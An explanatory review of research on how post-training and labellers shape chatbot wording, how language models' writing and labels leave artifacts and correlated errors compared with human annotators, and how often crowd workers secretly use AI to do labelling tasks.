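Juzek and Ward have run two experiments on whether people prefer text with the words that chatbots overuse. For their 2024 paper, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of short abstracts about the same research. ChatGPT had written one abstract in each pair with several of the 21 words and the other without any. In half of the pairs, the abstract with these words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with these words about 52% of the time, which is consistent with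 no preference.

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT and distrusted it. They also think that forcing the words in made some abstracts worse. For example, an abstract had to include "surpasses" even if nothing in the study surpassed anything.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design by letting the model generate its own wording. They first looked for words that become more common during post-training. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the post-trained "Instruct" model, and had each continue the text. Each model produced over two million words. The table shows how often some of the words occurred per million words.

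| Word | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had associated with chatbots. So post-training seems to produce much of the overuse, at least in Llama. The size of the increase is less certain for individual words. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the base model used it only about once (0.6 per million), and a second use would have halved the increase. "Radar" is probably on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

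The comparison does not show which part of post-training leads models to overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible source, since nobody has linked supervised fine-tuning to the overuse. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches wording, so it could easily be a source too.

To find out whether labellers would reward such words, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They scored each version by adding up how much more frequent its words had become during post-training. For 30 of the abstracts, they then paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, and asked which version they preferred. Almost half failed attention or speed checks. The rest gave 4,039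 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for a preference is weaker than the published statistics suggest. A chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from only about 213 people rating the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. The estimated preference was 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2. But that z-value compares 0.524 with zero, the figure if nobody ever chose the word-heavy version. A test for a preference would compare it with 0.5, the figure if people had none.

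The paper does not report a test against 0.5, but its figures allow one to be calculated. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.0158. Since 0.524 is 0.024 above an even split, the z-value against 0.5 is about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs, because people's preferences varied between pairs. Another 30 abstracts could easily have given a result of 50% or 55%.

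Even a more precise estimate of the preference would not show that it comes from African English, because nobody from elsewhere judged the same pairs. Americans might also have chosen the word-heavy versions 52% of the time. Juzek and Ward acknowledge they cannot tell whether the participants chose as they did because of their age, location or dialect, or because of the task itself.

The experiment also did not test "delve". Because people had become wary of the word, Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of the 21 words from their first paper. People may have become wary of "nuanced" too. They chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it did not. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, so it needs confirming. If familiarity with ChatGPT changes people's choices, experiments run since its release cannot show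 what labellers thought of "delve" in 2022.

If the 52.4% preference is real, preference training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by about 2.6, which is large enough to matter. But Juzek and Ward chose pairs with unusually large differences in vocabulary, so any preference between two ordinary responses would probably be smaller. The versions may also have differed in sentence structure, and labellers could have been responding to that instead.

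*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) has since extended the human-feedback explanation beyond vocabulary to a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis. It calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the figure's overuse, but describes this as an inference and does not compare base and post-trained models.

### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

Chooi looked for the labellers' English in the models' own writing. Remotasks closed to Nigerian workers in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi reasoned that Nigerians had probably helped to post-train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1. If labellers pass on their style, post-training should have shifted Llama 2's writing further towards Nigerian English than it shifted Llama 3.1's.

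Chooi gave the base and post-trained versions of both models the same prompts from two standard tests, then compared their bigrams with those in collections of Nigerian and US English. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

distance = √[ ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*) ]

KL is the divergence used in the penalty for preference training, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 if both texts use each bigram at the same rate and 1 if they have no bigrams in common. For example, if the only bigrams were "it is" and "it's a", and one text used them 80% and 20% of the time and the other 40% and 60%, the averages would be 60% and 40%. The two texts' KL divergences from those averages would be 0.132 and 0.117, and the distance would be the square root of their mean, or 0.35.

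For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to Nigerian English from the distance to US English. A larger difference means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to US English.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
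| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The base models had the same gap. Post-training widened it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and narrowed it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Chooi then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one case with the change in a similar case that lacked the suspected cause, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. The two changes differ by 0.0049 in the direction the theory predicts.

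Post-training moved both models further from both the Nigerian and US collections, but it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian one than from the US one. Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 as moving away from it, which is true only relative to US English. The effect is small, at less than 1% of the distances themselves, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

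The two collections differ in more than nationality. The US one is a sample from a corpus of contemporary American English, without its spoken and television material, while the Nigerian one is the written part of the International Corpus of English for Nigeria. Most English on the web is not Nigerian, yet both base models were closer to the Nigerian collection before any labeller had influenced them. This suggests that the collections contain different kinds of writing. If the Nigerian collection has more explanatory prose and the US one more stories, a model that learns to write textbook-like answers will seem more Nigerian. Chooi mentions this problem and could not find collections that matched in subject matter.

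The identity of the labellers is also inferred. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, in which it later bought a 49% stake, but Meta has not disclosed which workers trained which model. Even if Nigerians did contribute to Llama 2, Meta could have reused some of their labels for Llama 3.1 after the platform closed. Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access at the same time, so any effect of the closure might not be specifically Nigerian.

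Difference-in-differences also assumes that, without the change in labellers, post-training would have affected both models in the same way. That is doubtful, because Meta changed other things between the two models. Chooi notes that the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning may have differed. Meta had also adopted DPO for preference training by Llama 3, and the versions Chooi tested had 13 billion and 8 billion parameters. A new instruction to sound more conversational could have produced the same result even if the labellers had stayed the same.

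Chooi suggests making the same comparison for Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines, so if labellers' English passed into chatbots, only Kenyan English should show a shift. If both shifted, the labellers would be an unlikely cause.

### Contractions and "delve" in the two models

Chooi also looked for the individual bigrams behind the result. Each bigram's score was how much more common it was in Nigerian than in US English, multiplied by how much more post-training had increased it in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. "It is" and "is not" scored high because they were more common in Nigerian English and post-training had increased them more in Llama 2. "It's a" and "it's not" also scored high, but were linked to US English and Llama 3.1. Chooi reports that post-training moved Llama 2 away from contractions and Llama 3.1 towards them.

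This fits what Chooi says about English in Nigeria, where many people learn the language only at school and a formal style signals education. Because the two models moved in opposite directions, it is also less likely that post-training always makes models more formal. But Chooi cites a survey at one Nigerian college in which 87% of students used contractions in their writing, and labellers are often young, so they may use contractions too. The other high-scoring bigrams also seem to reflect differences in subject matter. The US list has "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories, while the Nigerian list has "such as" and "can be", which are common in explanations.

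The counts for "delve" do not help the theory. The table includes the figures for the two text collections.

| Text | Bigrams with "delve" | All bigrams | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 4 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

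Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian labellers, used "delve" more than Llama 2 did, but a split of 12 to 7 could easily arise by chance, so the counts do not show that Nigerian labellers made the word rarer. They are also too small to support the theory, although post-training multiplied the rate by eight in Llama 2 and by six in Llama 3.1, which would fit it. With one more "delve" bigram in the base model's text, Llama 2's increase would have been fourfold. Chooi draws no conclusion about "delve" from these counts.

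### Youth, haste and formal schooling

Labellers might prefer words like "intricate" for reasons unrelated to dialect. Juzek and Ward point out that labellers tend to be young and that almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Chatbots may have picked up young people's preferences and spread them faster than usual. If so, young people in Ohio and Lagos should prefer much the same words.

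Labellers may also favour certain words because they are in a hurry. If they have to judge an unfamiliar text quickly, they may treat those words as a sign of quality, because spotting them is easier than checking the content. The preference should then weaken when people have more time or know the subject. Juzek and Ward could not fully recreate rushed conditions in their experiments, because they paid about $15 an hour and excluded people who answered too fast.

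People with plenty of time may also mistake a formal style for knowledge. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says people used to be too quick to link quality of form with quality of content. But chatbots are not all equally formal. In the same article, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka says she compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" while Gemini tended to use "blood sugar". A general respect for formality would not explain that difference, which could come from different labellers, different instructions to them, or other choices by the two companies.

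Schooling can give people a strong reason to value formal English. Marcus Olang's *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT* describes the 40-minute composition in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, connect paragraphs with linking phrases, and use "wow words" from memorised lists. In a good composition, characters "strode purposefully" instead of walking. A labeller who had earned marks this way might well reward the same features in a chatbot's replies.

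Olang thinks his prose resembles ChatGPT's because both learned from formal writing, not because of labellers. He notes that language models train on books, academic papers and legal documents. Túbọ̀sún also points to the published text that models learn from. Shared sources could explain a general likeness, but they do not explain why Llama's use of so many of these words rose during post-training. Neither experiment compared people from different school systems, so the results do not settle whether schooling affected labellers' choices.

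A fixed regional preference also doesn't easily explain how fast chatbots' vocabulary changes. When Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing test with GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, forms of "delve" fell from about 218 to 42 per million words, while forms of "underscore" rose from about 89 to more than 2,700. The newer model worked from summaries that GPT-3.5 had written, which Juzek and Ward think may account for some of the difference. They also suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that labellers may have started to react against overused words. Either could explain why "delve" fell, but not why "underscore" rose so much.

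## How traces left by generative models differ from human ones

Research on "delve" compares chatbots with people doing other work, such as writing journal abstracts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, made a fairer comparison by giving language models the instructions that crowd workers followed to write SNLI. This lets researchers compare annotation artifacts with model artifacts, the regular patterns that a generative model leaves in the text or labels it produces.

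### The same writing task for people and models

The models were 2023 versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. Each wrote three hypotheses, one per label, for a third of the premises in SNLI's training set, producing about 134,000 sentence pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 93% of SNLI's, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

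They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and tested each classifier on every dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 33.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI (people) | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

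GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd's, but they were much easier to guess from the wording of the hypotheses. The classifier trained on people's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on other people's (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 used the same clues as people, but more consistently. In both datasets, vague words such as "activity" were clues to entailment, and "sleeping" was a clue to contradiction. But the crowd also wrote many hypotheses that followed no common pattern, and GPT-4 apparently wrote few of these. This would also explain why the classifier trained on GPT-4's data fell from 96% to 65% when it was tested on human writing.

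The models' habits were concentrated in a few words. "Swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions, so roughly a third of all its contradictions contain the word. The phrase "swimming in a pool" alone occurs more than 10,000 times. In the human-written SNLI, even "sleeping" appears in only about 3% of contradictions. A simple classifier limited to ten words scored over 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

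The models also copied more from the instructions than the crowd workers did. Two of the words that signalled a neutral label in Llama's hypotheses, "Someone" and "catch", came from the prompt's example of a neutral sentence. Llama used "Someone" about 4,000 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses. The same example may have influenced the crowd workers, but "Someone" was not among the strongest signals in their writing.

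The models may have learned some of these recipes from SNLI itself, which was public long before 2023. On average, a GPT-4 hypothesis and the human one for the same premise and label shared only about 20% of their words. The longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, adds that a manual review of thousands of examples found no sign of mere paraphrasing. But a model could pick up the dataset's style without reproducing its sentences. The longer version also found that people and models had some of the same stereotypes, such as associating men with violence, work and physical activity. Some model artifacts are therefore probably human traces that the model has learned and repeats more often than people do.

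Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures of 86 to 96% apply only to models from 2023. The closest newer evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer choices alone scored 39% on MMLU, most of which people wrote, and 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and choices. It scored 34% on SuperGPQA, which its developers wrote with help from a language model. Guessing on SuperGPQA would give 10%.

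Mixing human and model text can create another clue to the right answer. In MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong answers but none of the right ones, so a classifier can rule out choices that sound like GPT-4 Turbo. This clue can't explain the 61% on the imitation of MMLU, because a model wrote all of those choices. But the gap between 39% and 61% may not be due to authorship alone, because the original MMLU and the imitation contain different questions.

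### Do models make the same mistakes as each other?

A label contains no phrasing, so a model's traces can only appear in which texts it labels differently from people. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison on four datasets of subjective judgements, including sentiment and hate speech. Of the five models tested, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) matched the majority of human labellers most often and the minority least often. For one tweet, four people gave sentiment ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 4, while ChatGPT gave a 1 in all five runs. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels favoured majority opinions even more strongly. Some of the uniformity in ChatGPT's labels was to be expected, though, because running one model five times is more like asking one person five times than asking five people.

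Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four models with five prompts to make 20 artificial coders. Each judged whether 2,459 YouTube comments on news videos were rational, as human coders had already done. Most of the artificial coders agreed with the human label about 85% of the time, but their errors fell on the same comments far more often than independent errors would have. If the errors had been independent, all 20 coders would have matched the human label on about 4% of the comments (0.85²⁰), but they did so on about 20%. At least 13 of the 20 would have matched it on nearly every comment, but this happened on only about 80%.

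Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes by the human coders. If a coder mislabels a comment, 20 models that label it correctly will all be counted as wrong. But Stolwijk and colleagues found that the results best fitted the assumption that the models varied around an answer of their own on all but the easiest comments.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students agreed only moderately about which chatbot response was better (0.40 after correction for chance). The researchers also calculated which response several language models assigned a higher probability. Most pairs of models agreed at above 0.8, but most of these pairs consisted of a base model and its post-trained version, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The examples on which students strongly disagreed with each other were almost entirely different from those on which models did.

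In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion with newer models. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech was about taxes. The three researchers and 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5, labelled 100 texts per task. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

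| Tasks | Agreement between people | Agreement of models with people (excluding Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also disagreed with each other about three times as often on texts that had divided the human coders, which contradicts the pattern in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Crowd workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that attentive people are not clearly better labellers than recent models.

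The comparison may slightly favour the models. The coders had no training in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 had also helped write the instructions that the coders and the models followed.

A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make the same errors as other models. Suppose every person and every model gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong. The models all mislabel the same texts, while each person's errors are independent of other people's and of the models'. Any two people then agree on 82% of the labels, and so do any person and any model. A majority vote of many people would correct nearly all their errors, but a majority vote of the models would correct none.

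Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors caused by the model. After settling on correct labels, a developer has two new people repeat the task. If they choose a neighbouring category 10% of the time and the model does so 20% of the time, the method attributes 10/(10 + 20), or a third, of the model's errors to the task. This is only a rule of thumb, because it compares error rates without checking whether the people and the model mislabelled the same texts.

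### Prompt wording and socially acceptable answers

A developer can change a model's labels by changing a line in the prompt. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested how 17 models labelled 5,000 Bangla comments for hate speech. The prompts assigned the models annotator identities, such as male, female or Muslim, and varied in how detailed their instructions were. Minor changes in wording strongly affected the labels, and larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. The newest models tested dated from early 2025, so current ones may be more stable.

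Post-training may also make models avoid answers that sound offensive or extreme, much as survey respondents give answers that seem socially acceptable. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for this in three open models with 7 billion parameters, using tweets that people had labelled. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets on abortion as opposed, whereas Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as opposed and Zephyr only 27.9%. All three models labelled too many tweets as neutral.

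On hate speech and offensive language, the models did not lean the same way:

- Zephyr labelled 73% of the offensive tweets as harmless, but only 3% of the harmless ones as offensive.
- Mistral labelled 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen labelled 53% of them that way.
- Zephyr put the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, exactly the human figure, although it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. The two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

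Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell from 43.9% to 37.1% when the prompt stressed safety and fairness, and rose to 53.9% when the prompt asked it to reason before answering. The drop fits the idea that models avoid strong positions, but a small model may also label a tweet "neutral" because it can't interpret it. Kotte did not compare the models with their base versions, which would have helped show whether post-training was responsible.

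### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Researchers often use labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examined how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Conclusions from the model labels were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% of the time with the smallest. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology.

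Most of the errors were failures to detect a real difference. Errors were most common for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where about 70% of conclusions were wrong. A second team of human coders would probably have reversed some of these borderline results too, so models do not account for the whole 31%.

A dishonest researcher could exploit the variation between models and prompts by trying several combinations and reporting the one that gave the desired result. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one produced a significant result in the wrong direction. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that they could explain, so no style of prompt was reliably safer.

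The YouTube study shows how this can happen even when a model looks accurate. Human coders rated comments on satirical videos about as rational as comments on other news videos. All 20 artificial coders rated the comments on satirical videos as more rational, and for most the difference from the human result was statistically significant. Random mistakes would have weakened any real link between satire and rationality rather than creating one, so the models, or possibly the human coders, must have made different mistakes on the two kinds of video.

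Choosing the model with the best F1 score would not have helped. For rationality, the artificial coders with higher scores gave results further from the human result. But the 20 artificial coders came from only four models, so this is weak evidence that higher scores generally go with more bias.

Human labels offer some protection against false positives. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, while combining human and model labels without a correction gave them 30 to 40% of the time. Statistical corrections for the models' errors reduced false positives to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time.

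### Why extra model judges add little

The value of extra judges depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each judge's error on an item has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of *n* errors then has variance *n*σ² from the individual judges and *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

variance = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

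Adding judges shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n*, but ρ stays. With independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*, so *n* correlated judges are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.05 for a varied group of people and 0.6 for similar models, 100 people are equivalent to about 17 independent judges, and 100 models to fewer than 2. With 1,000 of each, the people are still equivalent to fewer than 20 independent judges and the models to fewer than 2.

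The correlation measures mistakes that judges share on particular items, such as misreading the same sarcastic comment. The formula does not cover a bias that is the same on every item, which averaging never removes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers. The models labelled sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli also estimated the effective number for groups of ten people, and the table adds the human correlations that follow from those estimates. AlphaNLI is a related test of choosing the more plausible of two explanations.

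| Dataset | Correlation, models | Effective number, nine models | Correlation, people | Effective number, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 4.0 |

On MNLI, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the output hardly affected the correlation, and asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.46.

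The direction of the difference between people and models is plausible, but the gap is probably smaller than the illustrative figures of 0.05 and 0.6 suggest. Because the human majority defines the correct answer, a mistake that most people share counts as correct, and any model that avoids it counts as wrong. Kohli's estimate also treats the 100 people as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups of labellers who make similar mistakes.

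Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's tests, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges based on related models and 0.34 between judges based on unrelated ones. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, although together they outperformed each individual judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch them.

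The pattern also appears in a newer test with objective answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some wrong options were tempting, and people might have chosen them too.

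### Human and model traces compared

The table compares typical cases, such as a crowd of independent labellers and a single model that writes or labels a whole dataset.

| | Human traces | Model traces |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Labellers' habits and views, the instructions, and working conditions | Training text (much of it human), post-training, and the prompt |
| Spread | Many patterns, most of them in a small share of examples | A few patterns, some of them in a large share of examples |
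| Correlation between judges' errors | 0.08 to 0.16 in Kohli's tests | 0.33 to 0.39 on average in the same tests |
| Stability over time | People are inconsistent from day to day, and the workforce changes | Steady for one version with fixed settings, but can change suddenly with a new version or prompt |
| Ease of detection | Partial-input tests find some; others require records of who labelled what | Often easy in text; harder in labels, because agreement between models can look like accuracy |
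| Remedy | Recruit a wider mix of people, revise the instructions, and collect more labels | Check a random sample against human labels, and compare several models and prompts |

The contrast weakens when human labellers are less independent. If a company uses one guide to teach all its labellers that long answers are more helpful, they may all overrate the same long answers. Suppose this raises the correlation between their errors from 0.05 to 0.4. A hundred labellers would then be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones instead of 17, much like a panel of models. A single labeller who writes many of the examples in a dataset can have a similar effect, as in OpenBookQA.

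Models can also differ more than the table suggests. On offensive language, Zephyr mostly missed offensive tweets, while the other two models Kotte tested wrongly flagged many more tweets as offensive. Combining models that err in opposite directions could cancel some of their errors, but a developer would need human labels to find out which way each one errs.

A shared guide can improve labels too. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task to cover unclear cases, agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar agreement with the coders. If the new rules capture what the researcher wants to measure, the labels have improved. But a rule that misclassifies every unclear case would raise agreement just as much for both people and models.

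## When labellers use AI to do the labelling

A crowd of labellers can also produce labels that resemble a single model's, because some of them use a model to do the task. A worker can paste a question into ChatGPT and submit the reply, have it polish a rough draft, or ask it which of two responses is better. The developer then records the result as human work, though it came partly or wholly from a model. Some employers forbid this, while others build a model's suggestions into the labelling tool.

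### How common it is

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early and widely cited estimate of how often labellers use AI. In June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each for 46 summaries, which condensed medical abstracts to about 100 words. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, recognised only six of ten test summaries written by ChatGPT, so the researchers trained their own classifier. They trained it on the original abstracts, 128 summaries that workers had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the instructions given to workers. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training.

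The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) more than a 50% chance of being AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) more than a 98% chance. Keystroke logs provided a partial check. At the stricter threshold, the classifier judged all five summaries typed without any pasting to be human. It classed 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract as AI-written. With so few summaries, though, the margins of error around the 33% and 46% estimates together span 20% to 61%. Condensing a medical abstract is also slow for a person and quick for ChatGPT, so workers had more reason than usual to use it.

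*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) describes a follow-up on Prolific a few weeks later, where AI use was nearly as common. Later studies looked at what people did more than how they wrote. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) logged keystrokes and looked for answers that participants could not have typed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on two platforms and flagged people who repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers with records of their work on Prolific.

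| Study | Platform and period | Evidence | AI-assisted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Wording | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, mid-2023 | Wording | 33–35% of 161 summaries |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Keystrokes | About 9% of 928 people |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Pasting, admissions | 8% of 50 people |
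| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Pasting, admissions | 84% of 49 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | ChatGPT histories | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The lowest figure covers every kind of study the volunteers took part in, including many where a chatbot would have been little help. Of the volunteers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 people produced 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because three quarters of the volunteers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. Also, only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original study of ChatGPT histories completed it and donated theirs, and people who often pasted Prolific tasks into ChatGPT had a good reason not to donate. But all the volunteers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should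 raise the figure.

Mechanical Turk has problems besides chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. Fully automated answers seem rare on other platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found signs of them in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, but in under 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 other companies. Prolific funded the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the company's detector.

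None of these studies measured AI use among the contractors who write and compare responses for AI companies. Much of their work is closer to summarising an abstract than to filling in a questionnaire, so the 1% figure may be a poor estimate of their AI use.

### What researchers and employers do about it

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 experienced researchers had noticed AI-written answers. This does not show how common AI use is, because a researcher who saw one such answer counts the same as one who saw hundreds. Nine of the 155 people who took the survey admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

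Of the 44, 28 had noticed a style that sounded like AI, and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Nineteen mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 answers that closely resembled other workers'. Only five had used detection software, and nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Most of these signs are matters of judgement, and the survey could not show how often they were right.

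The researchers still acted on them. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a warning label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without special treatment. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions and 17 blocked workers, while 13 took no action against anyone.

The best account of commercial work comes from Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September. Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said it happened "all the time". One admitted using AI and showed him what the contractor presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it forbids the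 use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts are good evidence that dismissals happen, but they don't give a rate. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught, but an internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, so that could be a small or a large share.

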